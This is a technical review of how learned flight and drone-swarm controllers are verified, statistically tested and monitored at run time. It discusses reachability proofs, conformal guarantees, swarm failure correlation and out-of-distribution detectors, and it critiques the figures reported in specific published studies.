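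Verification results can depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. In VerticalCAS, a pilot can choose among several accelerations after each advisory. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a failure if the pilot always picks the worst one. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) describes a method that covers all the choices together, which is closer to what an aviation authority would want to know.

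On the single pendulum, three tools verified the controller and the fourth, immrax, falsified it. The immrax developers had assumed that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the other tools held each command for 0.05 seconds. The written requirement also needs checking, because the competition report says the aim for attitude control is to show that the requirement does not hold, but three tools proved that it does.

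The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became up to about three times as fast on several of them. Akinwande and colleagues apply linear bounds to the whole flight at once, so that the program tracks how the state at one step depends on earlier ones. They report that this significantly improves on existing tools. Their method uses discrete time steps, so on its own it does not cover what happens between them.

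### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a vehicle model applies to the real vehicle only if the model's bounds contain the real behaviour. Testers can include bounded disturbances and model errors in the reachable set, but they need flight or wind-tunnel data to justify those bounds. If the bounds are too wide, the reachable set may grow until the proof fails.

The way a model represents time can also introduce errors. The competition's discrete-time versions use Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this method makes the amplitude of a steady oscillation at 1 radian per second grow by 28 per cent in 5 seconds. A proof about that model would describe a vehicle that oscillates more than the real one. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic are a smaller risk, but Bak and Tran warn that they can invalidate the results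 of some verification tools.

Controllers with high-dimensional states remain hard to verify because the number of pieces to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables that are split. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. For a swarm of ten such vehicles with 12 state variables each, cutting every variable's range in half once would produce about 10³⁶ pieces. Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied a learned collision avoidance policy in a simplified two-dimensional setting in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, to find out whether verification was possible even in principle.

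Camera inputs raise a different problem, because the tester has to define the set of images the camera might produce. Julian and colleagues bounded the change in each pixel for their taxiing aircraft, but a shadow or a wet runway changes many pixels by large amounts in a pattern. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) proposes using learned models of the surroundings to define the possible images. A proof based on such a model covers only the images the model can represent, so the tester still has to show that these include those the real camera will produce.

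### Controllers that are easier to verify

Using smaller networks is one response to these difficulties, but the number of steps may be the greater obstacle. No controller in the competition had more than a thousand neurons, but many flight policies are no larger. The quadrotor network of Kunapuli and colleagues, for example, has 768 hidden units. The competition's quadrotor controller issues 50 commands in a 5-second flight, whereas the Citation policy issued 2,000 in a 20-second rollout. The cart-pole benchmark, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has 500 steps, and CORA verified it only for a set of starting states with less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

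Kresse and colleagues instead simplify what the network computes. Their controllers divide the state space into a finite number of cells and issue one fixed command in each, so the verifier can use the exact command for every state in a cell. They cite earlier experiments in which such coarse controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks on demanding simulated tasks.

This structure also allows repairs to the controller when a proof fails. At the state where the failure occurs, the program looks for another command that keeps the vehicle safe. If it finds none, it moves back one step and looks for a command that is safe for one step longer, and so on towards the start. It then changes only the affected cells, checks that the changes are compatible, and runs the proof again. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers this way for cruise control, a car and a docking spacecraft.

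Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify. For the set-based navigation controller, each training step used a whole set of possible states around the current one, which encourages the network to respond similarly to all of them. CORA verified this controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it about six times as fast. The two networks have the same size and task, so this is good evidence that training affects verification speed, but it comes from only one pair of controllers. Sasaki and colleagues do not say whether the set-based controller performed worse than the standard one. The start set was also small, a square 0.2 units wide with the robot at rest and facing a fixed direction.

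When a full proof isn't feasible, testers can settle for a probabilistic guarantee. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this for the VerticalCAS networks. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines reachable sets with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin for the next case.

For example, a tester could run 1,000 independent rollouts and record the largest deviation from the planned path in each. The next rollout from the same distribution has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying within the 991st smallest of these deviations. The 99 per cent is an average over all the sets of 1,000 rollouts the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a margin that is too narrow.

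Like the failure-rate bounds of Vincent and colleagues, this calculation is the same for a camera-based policy or a swarm. However, it no longer supports a claim about every condition in the set, and it again depends on a stated distribution. Ruling out rare failures also still takes many rollouts. The highest probability this method can guarantee with n rollouts is n/(n + 1), so reducing the permitted chance of leaving the margin to one in a million takes 999,999 rollouts.

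## Testing against manoeuvring targets and in swarms

An evading target, or an aircraft that turns to avoid a drone, responds to the controller, so its motion has no fixed distribution, unlike wind. A failure probability therefore holds only for a stated behaviour of the other vehicles.

### Failure rates that depend on someone else's choices

Let b be the rule by which the other vehicles choose each action from what they observe. With b fixed, the remaining conditions are random and the controller has a failure probability P(b). The tester can report a weighted average of P(b) over several rules, the largest P(b) within a bounded set of rules, or each P(b) separately.

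A weighted average of results across target behaviours suits ordinary air traffic, where records show how often each behaviour occurs. It is much less useful against an opponent, who chooses how often to use each behaviour and can change that after learning where the controller fails. If the tester reports the result for each behaviour separately, readers can apply their own weights, but the results still don't cover behaviours that weren't tested.

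Testing a controller against a complete list of fixed manoeuvres can still understate the danger from an opponent who reacts. Suppose a drone has to pass another aircraft, which starts above it half the time and below it half the time. The controller fails if an aircraft above it descends or an aircraft below it climbs. An aircraft that always descends causes a failure in 50 per cent of encounters, and so does one that always climbs. An aircraft that descends when it starts above the drone and climbs when it starts below can cause a failure every time. Testing only the two fixed manoeuvres would miss this.

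A worst case over a bounded set of manoeuvres can include such reactions. For example, a reachable set that allows any acceleration within a stated limit at every moment covers whatever a reactive opponent does within that limit. The collision avoidance proof by Bak and Tran doesn't cover reactions, because it assumes an intruder that flies straight. Trained adversaries like those of Guo and colleagues do react, but the bad behaviour they find isn't necessarily the worst possible.

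The tester also has to justify the acceleration limit, because a real opponent may exceed one that is too low.

### How published missile studies test their controllers

Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, compared three autopilots in simulation: a conventional one, a learned one, and a conventional one with gains that a learned policy adjusts during flight. The test cases, of 5,000 runs each, varied errors in the aerodynamic model, distortion of the sensor's view by the nose cone, and the strength and type of the target's manoeuvres. Most cases changed one factor at a time from a common baseline. None combined the largest aerodynamic errors with the largest sensor distortion, so the tests could have missed failures that occur only when both are present.

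Gaudet reported results separately for each target behaviour, which is the most useful part of the test design. The conventional autopilot succeeded in 98, 66 and 47 per cent of runs against the three behaviours, and in 70 per cent, their average, against an equal mixture. An opponent who used only the hardest behaviour would reduce its success rate from 70 to 47 per cent. The learned autopilot's results varied less, at 99, 95 and 90 per cent.

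Averages within one behaviour can hide just as much variation. When the timing of one manoeuvre varied at random, the learned autopilot succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, but at one fixed timing on the edge of the training range it succeeded in only 63 per cent. The conventional autopilot did worst at a different timing, so the test points that expose one controller's weakness may miss another's. At a third timing, outside the training range, all three autopilots succeeded in every run, so leaving the training range does not always make a test harder.

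Gaudet also tested changed start conditions and two unfamiliar target behaviours. Of seven start parameters, only one moved entirely outside its training range. Four had wider ranges that included the old ones, one had a narrower range and one stayed the same. The learned autopilot succeeded in 92 per cent of runs with the changed start conditions alone, 92 per cent with one unfamiliar behaviour added and 70 per cent with the other. Gaudet concludes that the autopilot generalises well. That seems fair for the start conditions and one of the behaviours, but the fall to 70 per cent is large, although the other two autopilots did worse. Both unfamiliar behaviours also closely resembled one used in training.

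With 5,000 runs, chance shifts a success rate of 95 per cent by about 0.6 percentage points either way, far less than the gaps between behaviours, so running more simulations would add little. The main doubts concern what the simulator left out. The targets manoeuvred at random times without reacting to the interceptor, and the autopilots received the exact relative velocity, although Gaudet notes that estimating it affects performance significantly.

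The published results include success rates, rates of breaking a structural load limit, and average control effort. They don't include confidence intervals or details of the worst runs, so readers can't tell whether the controllers failed by a small margin. A load violation rate of "0.0 per cent" could mean zero, one or two violations in 5,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on the true rate between 0.06 and 0.13 per cent.

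Gaudet argues that the conventional autopilot also cannot be proven stable when the aerodynamics are nonlinear and uncertain, so every version needs extensive random simulation before a flight test. This is reasonable, but random simulation against scripted targets cannot replace a search for the target behaviour that is hardest for each controller.

An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Missile Autopilot Design* (Cortez, Peter and colleagues, 2021), used a stricter definition of success. A run had to meet five limits together, on steady tracking error, overshoot, fin deflection, and control noise in each of two phases. The written requirement gives the limit on steady error as a percentage, but the success test uses a fixed acceleration. The two limits agree for only one size of command, so a controller could pass the test without meeting the requirement.

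Cortez and colleagues trained on commands of random size and timing but tested on fixed ones. Fixed commands make controllers easy to compare because all are tested on the same task, but estimating a failure rate also requires a separate set of random commands.

### Few flights, secret results and no safe fallback

An aircraft can repeat a test several times in a day, but a full intercept test usually destroys the interceptor and often the target. Ten successes in ten flights would still allow a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With two flights for each of five target behaviours, the upper limit for any one behaviour would be 78 per cent. Flight tests can check the simulator, but most of the evidence about failure rates has to come from simulation.

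Governments also have good reason to keep the results secret, because a list of the behaviours that defeat a controller would help an opponent. Outsiders may therefore see only a pooled success rate, the least informative summary. An independent assessor who had the full list could at least publicly confirm how many behaviours the testers tried, who chose them, and whether the limits were set before the tests.

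An interceptor in its last seconds may have no safe fallback. A drone can switch to a simpler controller that hovers or lands, and an aircraft can level its wings, but an interceptor that flies safely past its target has still failed its task. A conventional autopilot could take over, but the success rate in those runs would then depend on that autopilot. Ending the flight protects people on the ground but also fails the task. Testers therefore need separate failure conditions for missing the objective and endangering people, with a rate for each.

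### One drone and the whole group

When all members of a swarm run the same policy, the tester knows how each one will behave and can treat the group as one closed loop. That loop has an ordinary failure probability as long as they all run the same software version, but it is difficult to decide which members' failures to count.

In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for 47-gram quadrotors and compared it with two conventional planners, EGO-Swarm 2 and HDSM. Eight simulated drones either crossed a corridor full of obstacles or swapped goals, so that their paths intersected. A drone succeeded if it came within 10 centimetres of its goal without a collision, and the group succeeded only if all eight drones did. Each method had 50 runs per task.

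If each of the 8 drones succeeded independently with probability p, all 8 would succeed with probability p⁸. The table compares p⁸ with the measured group success rate. Its last column gives the average number of failed drones per failed run.

| Method and task | One drone (p) | p⁸ | Whole group | Failed drones per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN, corridor | 97.5% | 81.7% | 88% | 1.7 |
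| EGO-Swarm 2, corridor | 95.0% | 66.3% | 78% | 1.8 |
| HDSM, corridor | 76.5% | 11.7% | 30% | 2.7 |
| LEARN, swapping goals | 84.3% | 25.5% | 48% | 2.4 |
| EGO-Swarm 2, swapping goals | 86.0% | 29.9% | 44% | 2.0 |
| HDSM, swapping goals | 73.5% | 8.5% | 34% | 3.2 |

The group rate is always well below the rate for one drone, so the 95 per cent figure would badly mislead a customer who needs all eight drones to arrive. The group rate is also always above p⁸, which means that failures tend to occur in the same runs. In the corridor, EGO-Swarm 2 had 20 failures in 400 drone flights, and they fell in 11 of the 50 runs. Scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 17.

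A collision between two drones makes both fail at once. A difficult arrangement of obstacles can also defeat several drones in the same run, and a drone knocked off course can hit a third. A tester cannot tell these causes of joint failure apart using the rates alone, but could do so by recording when each collision happened and which drones were involved, and by repeating every obstacle layout with new starting positions. If the same layouts keep producing failures, they are probably the common cause.

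Linked failures raise the chance that every drone succeeds, but they also make large losses more likely. Suppose each of eight drones succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, about one run in 2,700 loses four or more drones. If every failure came from a shared fault that disabled the whole group, 95 per cent of runs would lose no drones and the other 5 per cent would lose all eight. A report should therefore state how many runs lost one drone, two drones and so on.

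The two measures can rank methods differently. When drones swapped goals, EGO-Swarm 2 did slightly better per drone and LEARN slightly better per group. Chiu and colleagues suggest that LEARN has higher group rates because its training reward is summed over all the drones. This seems doubtful, because the total is the same whether eight equal failures occur in one run or in eight separate runs.

Some of the published figures need checking. EGO-Swarm 2's 95 per cent success rate should count only collision-free flights, but the same line of results gives an obstacle collision rate of 12 per cent. Several rates from other tests in the paper, such as 87.8 and 83.7 per cent, are impossible with 50 runs but match 43 and 41 successes in 49. One run seems to be missing from each of these tests, and if that run failed, leaving it out inflates the success rate.

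### What 50 runs and 15 runs establish

Chiu and colleagues claim that LEARN outperforms the planners by 10 per cent. In the corridor, LEARN's group succeeded in 44 of 50 runs and EGO-Swarm 2's in 39. Two equally good methods would differ by at least five successes by chance in nearly a quarter of such comparisons. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 220 runs per method. Fewer runs could be enough if every method flew the same layouts and the results were compared layout by layout.

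Each run counts as one trial for the group rate, even though it involves eight drones. Failures cluster within runs, so the 400 drone flights used to calculate the individual rates are not independent trials. A tester can estimate a confidence interval for the individual rate by resampling whole runs instead of single drones.

*AttentionSwarm* (Tadevosyan, Serpiva and colleagues, 2025) provides much thinner evidence for its learned controller, which races two small quadrotors through a gate past moving obstacles. It reports 15 racing runs in total, and an accuracy of 100 per cent with one obstacle and 95 per cent with three. A success rate of 95 per cent, even after rounding, requires at least 19 trials, so 15 runs cannot produce it. Counting each drone separately gives 30 results, but the nearest possible rates are then 93.3 and 96.7 per cent. The figure may come from another set of runs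 or from a measure other than the share of successful runs, but the paper does not define "accuracy".

Even the perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, because 15 successes in 15 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent. If the 15 runs were divided between the two obstacle settings, with eight for one obstacle, the limit for those eight would be 31 per cent.

Tadevosyan and colleagues report landing success rates of 87 per cent for their controller and 80 per cent for an earlier one, SafeSwarm. They don't give the number of landings, but these rates would match 13 and 12 successes in 15, a difference of one landing. With 15 landings each, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 60 to 98 per cent and from 52 to 96 per cent, so the success rates would give almost no reason to prefer either controller. Mean landing precision was also nearly identical, at 3.02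 and 3.04 centimetres.

They also claim that their method formally guarantees safety, but they describe the safety constraint as soft, which means it penalises violations during training but does not prevent them in flight. A success rate below 100 per cent is hard to reconcile with a guarantee, unless the drones that failed missed the gate without hitting anything.

### Varying swarm size, clutter and communication

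Testing a policy at several swarm sizes shows whether it still works in larger groups than it trained with. In the corridor, increasing the group from 8 to 24 drones reduced the success rate of a single LEARN drone from 97.5 to 88.2 per cent, and the whole group's success rate from 88 to 16 per cent. If drones failed independently, each would need a success rate of 99.8 per cent for all 24 to arrive in 95 per cent of runs.

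Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the range to 128 drones. They trained a policy in groups of 8, where each drone observed six neighbours, and tested it in larger groups with and without extra training at the new size:

| Drones | Collisions per drone per minute, no extra training | With extra training |
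|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 48 | 2.43 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 5.36 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 8.63 | 1.37 |

Extra training helped greatly with 32 or more drones, but in a swarm of 128, each drone still averaged 1.37 collisions per minute, or one every 44 seconds. If each collision involves two drones, the whole swarm has about 88 a minute. Batra and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding that 128 drones can avoid collisions.

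Chiu and colleagues attribute most of the collisions in large swarms to cascades, in which one collision leads to others. The collision rate per drone does not show whether this is right, because ten separate accidents and one accident that leads to nine more give the same count. Testers can distinguish these cases by counting the first collision in each chain separately from those that follow it. In the simulator, drones bounce off each other and continue with random changes in speed and spin, so a gentler or harsher bounce would change the number of later collisions.

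Adding drones to a room of fixed size increases both the size of the group and the crowding. A tester can separate the two effects with one sweep that adds drones and enlarges the room in proportion, and another that shrinks the room and keeps the number of drones fixed. If collisions per drone rise only in the second sweep, the cause is crowding rather than group size.

Comparing obstacle density between layouts requires a common measure. Chiu and colleagues use the average distance a drone could travel in a random direction before hitting an obstacle, divided by the drone's radius and by the number of drones. With an average distance of 1.84 metres, a radius of 4.6 centimetres and eight drones, this gives 1.84/(0.046 × 8) = 5. Tripling the number of drones reduces the value to 1.7, and so does cutting the average distance to a third. All three methods did worse as the value fell. But nothing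 shows that the two changes are equally hard for a policy, so it's safer to vary them separately and use the combined measure only as a summary.

In the communication test, drones broadcast their position and velocity at rates from 50 times a second down to 5. The group rate in the corridor stayed between 84 and 88 per cent. When drones swapped goals, it varied between 41 and 53 per cent with no trend. This is good evidence that the policy tolerates slower updates at these speeds. At the usual half a metre per second and the lowest broadcast rate, a drone moves only 10 centimetres between messages, about its own width. The test did not use rates low enough to find where communication becomes a problem.

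Slow messages are also easier to cope with than lost ones. If a radio sends 50 messages a second and loses half of them at random, the chance that a given message and the next nine are all lost, leaving a fifth of a second of silence, is about 1 in 1,000. But interference can silence the same radio for two seconds, during which a drone moves a metre. The test should therefore include long gaps as well as a lower average rate. It should also cut off every drone at once, since a shared loss can cause linked failures that a fault in one radio would not. Similarly, a tester might first disable one range sensor on one drone, then the same sensor on all of them.

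### Deadlock, and a planner with a proof

A group can also fail without a collision if its members block each other and stop making progress. This is called deadlock, and it should be counted separately from collisions. With 24 drones swapping goals, EGO-Swarm 2 stalled before it could plan any paths, which gave it a much lower collision rate. Reporting only collisions would have made it look like the safest method.

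A tester can detect a collision when it happens, but can detect deadlock only by setting a time limit, so the number of deadlocks depends on that limit. A group stuck after 60 seconds may clear itself by 90. It's useful to publish arrival times so that readers can apply a different limit. Deadlock is often less serious than a collision because an operator may be able to intervene, but hovering drones must eventually land and may have nowhere to do so.

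*Online Distributed Trajectory Planning for Quadrotor Swarm with Feasibility Guarantee* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that rules out collisions under stated assumptions but can still deadlock. Every 0.2 seconds, each drone shares the path it planned in the previous step. The planner uses these paths to set boundaries that keep each pair of drones a safe distance apart, and each drone must plan its next path on its own side. The old path, extended by a stop at its end, always satisfies the new boundaries, so a safe plan exists at every step. If the drones start without a collision, then by induction they never collide.

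The proof assumes that:

- the drones follow their planned paths accurately;
- messages arrive without delay or loss;
- the planner already knows where the free space is.

In simulations with 10 to 60 drones in a small empty room, the planner failed only through deadlock. A competing planner that penalised collisions but did not forbid them had collisions in all its failed runs, even though Park and colleagues judged it by a smaller safety distance. Their planner also succeeded in all 30 runs in each of two environments with obstacles. The proof rules out collisions in those runs and any others that satisfy its assumptions, but it does not rule out deadlock. Thirty clean runs in one environment are still consistent with a deadlock rate of up to 9.5 per cent.

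Learned policies such as LEARN lack the planner's proven guarantee, but they need less information. A LEARN drone receives only the position and velocity of its two nearest neighbours and carries no map. The planner's guarantee would apply on that hardware only with reliable messages and a map of the free space, so a fair comparison would test both methods under the same communication and sensing faults.

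Park and colleagues also flew ten real quadrotors through a maze for about 70 seconds. The drones did not follow their paths exactly, and some came closer together than the intended safe distance. The planner's margin was large enough that none touched, but the proof no longer applied because one of its assumptions had failed. A single laptop calculated all ten paths and a motion-capture system measured the drones' positions, so the flight did not test the assumption about messages between drones.

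## Measuring uncertainty while the controller is running

In the maze flight by Park and colleagues, the proof that the drones would not collide stopped applying when they strayed from their planned paths. An onboard monitor can detect this by comparing each drone's position with its plan many times a second. Monitors can also estimate how much to trust the policy's next command, or check whether the current state resembles the training data. Most of the evidence on how well these monitors work comes from related systems, such as image detectors and piloted aircraft, and little of it concerns policies trained by reinforcement learning.

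### Why a policy's own spread is not an error estimate

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind the Citation controller, trains the policy to choose action a in state s with a probability density proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Q is the learned estimate of future reward, and the temperature α sets how strongly training favours randomness. Near the best action a*, Q is roughly a parabola, Q* − c(a − a*)²/2, where c sets how quickly Q falls as a moves away from a*. The action then has a normal distribution with mean a* and variance α/c.

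With α = 0.02 and c = 2 per square degree, the standard deviation is 0.1°. Doubling the temperature raises it to 0.14° and leaves the mean command unchanged. If ice on the wing moves the best command by 3° but training never included ice, Q stays the same. The mean command is then wrong by 3°, and the standard deviation is still 0.1°. The standard deviation depends on Q's estimate of the reward lost by choosing a different command, and that estimate may be wrong in the same places as the policy.

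### Ensembles, dropout and distributions of returns

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, with different random seeds or different samples of the data. If M networks return the outputs μ₁ to μ_M, with mean μ̄, their disagreement is

s² = (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The networks tend to agree where training data were plentiful and to extrapolate differently elsewhere, so the standard deviation s of their outputs measures epistemic uncertainty. For example, five networks might return elevator commands of 2.1°, 2.2°, 2.3°, 2.4° and 2.5° in a familiar state, and −1.0°, 0.5°, 2.3°, 4.0° and 5.7° in an unfamiliar one. The mean is 2.3° in both states, but s rises from 0.14° to 2.4°. Networks that predict the vehicle's next state can also each estimate the variance σᵢ² due to gusts and noise. The total variance is then (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + s², where the first term is the aleatoric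 part and the second is the epistemic part.

The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, because networks trained in one simulator can share its errors. Policies can also disagree when each is safe. For example, one may avoid a tree by turning left and another by turning right, although the average of their commands would steer into the tree. Disagreement is easier to interpret in an ensemble that predicts the vehicle's motion than in an ensemble of policies, because a given command in a given state has only one correct prediction, apart from noise.

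Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, the software switches off each hidden unit with probability p at every step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one unit. All the units are normally on in flight, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random, runs the network T times on the same observation and takes the variance of the T outputs. This imitates an ensemble and, like an ensemble, is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty.

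This variance depends on the dropout probability p, which the developer chooses. For an output layer that sums hidden values hᵢ with weights wᵢ, dropout in that layer gives a variance of [p/(1 − p)] Σ (wᵢhᵢ)². With the same weights, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation. The method also takes time, since running the quadrotor network of Kunapuli and colleagues 50 times would need 7 million multiplications per command instead of 140,000.

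A distributional value function predicts the distribution of possible returns, where the return is the discounted total of future rewards, while an ordinary value function predicts only the average. Training adjusts the predicted return Z so that Z(s, a) and r + γZ(s′, a′) have nearly the same distribution, where r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Many versions output a set of quantiles. To find the value q that a fraction τ of returns fall below, they minimise the average of a loss equal to τ(z − q) when the return z is above q and (1 − τ)(q − z) when it is below. For τ = 0.9, an underestimate is penalised nine times as heavily as an equal overestimate, so the average loss is smallest when 90 per cent of returns are below q.

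The spread of the quantiles captures aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if nine gust histories in ten give a return of 100 and the tenth causes a crash with a return of 0, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 30, however long training continues. In a state unlike any in training, the quantiles are extrapolated and may be misleadingly close together. They also barely reflect distant dangers, because with γ = 0.99 and 100 commands a second, a penalty five seconds ahead has only 0.7 per cent of its full weight.

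*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Homola, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied this idea to reinforcement learning on a simulated Cessna Citation II. The algorithm uses the spread of returns to guide learning, so that the policy needs fewer training flights. Homola compared it with soft actor-critic and an earlier distributional version in thirteen scenarios, including ice, a shifted centre of gravity and restricted ailerons, and reports faster learning and better fault tolerance. These results are evidence that the spread is useful in training, but they do not show whether a wide spread during a flight predicts a failure. One reason for caution is that the earlier version's distributions could be badly formed early in training, as Homola notes.

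### Conformal prediction with 99 scores

None of these estimators comes with an error rate. When an ensemble's standard deviation is 0.5°, its typical error might be 0.3° or 3°. Calibration determines how large the errors are by comparing the estimates with real outcomes. Conformal prediction, which the verification section used to set a margin for whole rollouts, can calibrate any score, even one from a poor model.

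Suppose a model predicts an aircraft's roll angle one second ahead. The tester runs 99 separate rollouts, picks one random moment from each and records the size of the prediction error there. For n scores and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and an error rate of 5 per cent, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8°, the monitor gives each prediction a range of 1.8° on either side.

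If the next flight comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 per cent (assuming no ties). A bad model widens the range but does not invalidate the guarantee.

As with the margin for whole rollouts, an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold that is too low. About one in 40 calibration sets of 99 cases gives a threshold that covers less than 90 per cent of future cases. The 5 per cent is also an average over flight conditions. If 10 per cent of moments are gusty, the range could contain the true angle 99 per cent of the time in calm air but only 59 per cent in gusts, and still contain it 95 per cent of the time overall.

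The guarantee covers one prediction at a time, so it is weaker for a whole trajectory. If errors at different steps were independent, the chance that 100 predictions all stay within range would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. In practice errors last for many steps, so the true chance is between 0.6 and 95 per cent. Because of this dependence, 99 consecutive moments from one flight cannot replace 99 flights. The simplest solution is to score each rollout by its largest error, as in the verification example. The guarantee then covers every step of a new flight at once, but the range is wider.

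Distribution shift undermines the ranking argument, because the new error no longer comes from the same distribution as the others. If the shift changes no event's probability by more than δ, the error rate is at most ε + δ, but a tester rarely knows δ. The effect can be large. In *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), an early version of a drone controller, trained to imitate an expert planner, had a median velocity error of 0.02 metres per second on the expert's flights, yet failed all 60 of its simulated missions. Its error was 0.50 metres per second in states that a later version reached on its own. A threshold calibrated on the expert's flights would probably have been far too small for those states.

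### A conformal warning for test pilots

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor that warns a test pilot when to abandon a manoeuvre. The simulated aircraft has a linear model and uses a conventional feedback controller, not reinforcement learning. In every simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The aircraft's exact response is unknown, so each simulation draws it at random from a known range. A flight becomes unsafe when sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds earlier.

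The monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the last three measurements, which are 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear model to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
2. It finds the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest stored example from an unsafe flight, and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe example. A low score therefore means danger.
3. It compares the score with a conformal threshold and warns the pilot if the score is at or below it.

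The threshold came from the scores of 50 unsafe simulated flights. For a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 49th of the 50 scores. Fifty flights cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, unless the monitor warns all the time. Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 10 separate datasets and tested on 500 flights. The measured miss rate stayed below the permitted one, and the monitor usually gave no warning on safe flights.

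A simpler monitor, which used the same prediction but compared the predicted sideways acceleration directly with the limit, did better. The nearest-example method is therefore worth its extra complexity mainly when the limit cannot be calculated quickly in flight, for instance when it depends on structural loads.

A 0.25-second warning also gives a person very little time to react. The pilots in the ACAS X simulations took five seconds to obey an instruction, so this monitor seems better suited to triggering an automatic abort. The miss rate, like the success rate in the re-entry study, is an average over hypothetical vehicles. In this simulation an aircraft's properties determine the whole manoeuvre, so if the monitor misses the danger for one aircraft, it will miss it every time that aircraft repeats the manoeuvre.

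### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an observation resembles the training data. The simplest version sets a range for each input, but this overlooks unusual combinations. In level flight, for example, a slower aircraft needs a higher angle of attack. Suppose the two have a correlation of −0.9 in training, and the aircraft now has both a speed and an angle of attack 1.5 standard deviations above average. Neither value is unusual alone. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

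d = √[(x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)],

where x is the observation, m the training mean and C the covariance matrix. Here d is 6.7. If the angle were 1.5 standard deviations below average instead, d would be only 1.5.

An input's familiarity does not determine whether a network will make an error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* therefore compares three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. This network is an image detector, not a reinforcement learning policy. An operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended approach. An out-of-distribution monitor compares each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. A model-scope monitor compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

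The detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 simulated test images. The last column of the table follows from the published figures:

| Monitor | Errors caught (share of all images) | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
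| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors were barely better at finding errors than rejecting images at random, which would be right 20.2 per cent of the time. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected almost a third of all images unnecessarily. The study concludes that this reduces availability too much for a safety-critical system.

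The out-of-distribution monitor appears to perform much better on deliberately degraded images. With the mildest level of random noise, it caught all of the detector's errors, but it also rejected 99.8 per cent of the images, including nearly all of the 68 per cent that the detector handled correctly. The study describes such rejection rates as acceptable because this kind of degradation is rare. That is reasonable for a broken camera but less so for fog. In the thickest simulated fog, the monitor rejected 95 per cent of images even though the detector was right on 71 per cent, and a crew in fog may have few other ways to see the runway.

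### Missed failures, false alarms and warning time

A monitor's miss rate is the share of failures it does not warn of in time, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe periods in which it gives a warning. The chance that a particular warning is right depends on both rates and on how common failures are.

Suppose a failure follows one in every 1,000 ten-second periods of flight, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of failures with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. In 100,000 periods there are 100 failures, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 1,998 of the 99,900 safe periods, so only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or 4.5 per cent, are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would still leave about half of the alarms false. A pilot who gets frequent false alarms may start to ignore them, and an automatic system that acts on every alarm would keep interrupting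 safe flights.

Tests made up mostly of difficult flights therefore make a monitor look better than it is. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) studied more than 5,000 simulated drone flights they had generated to challenge PX4-Avoidance, an open-source module that steers drones around obstacles. The module does not use reinforcement learning. They asked whether an unstable planned path, with waypoints that keep shifting, is a sign of danger. Such instability preceded 64 per cent of unsafe states in one dataset and 89 per cent in the other, and 50 and 74 per cent of unstable decisions, respectively, led to an unsafe state.

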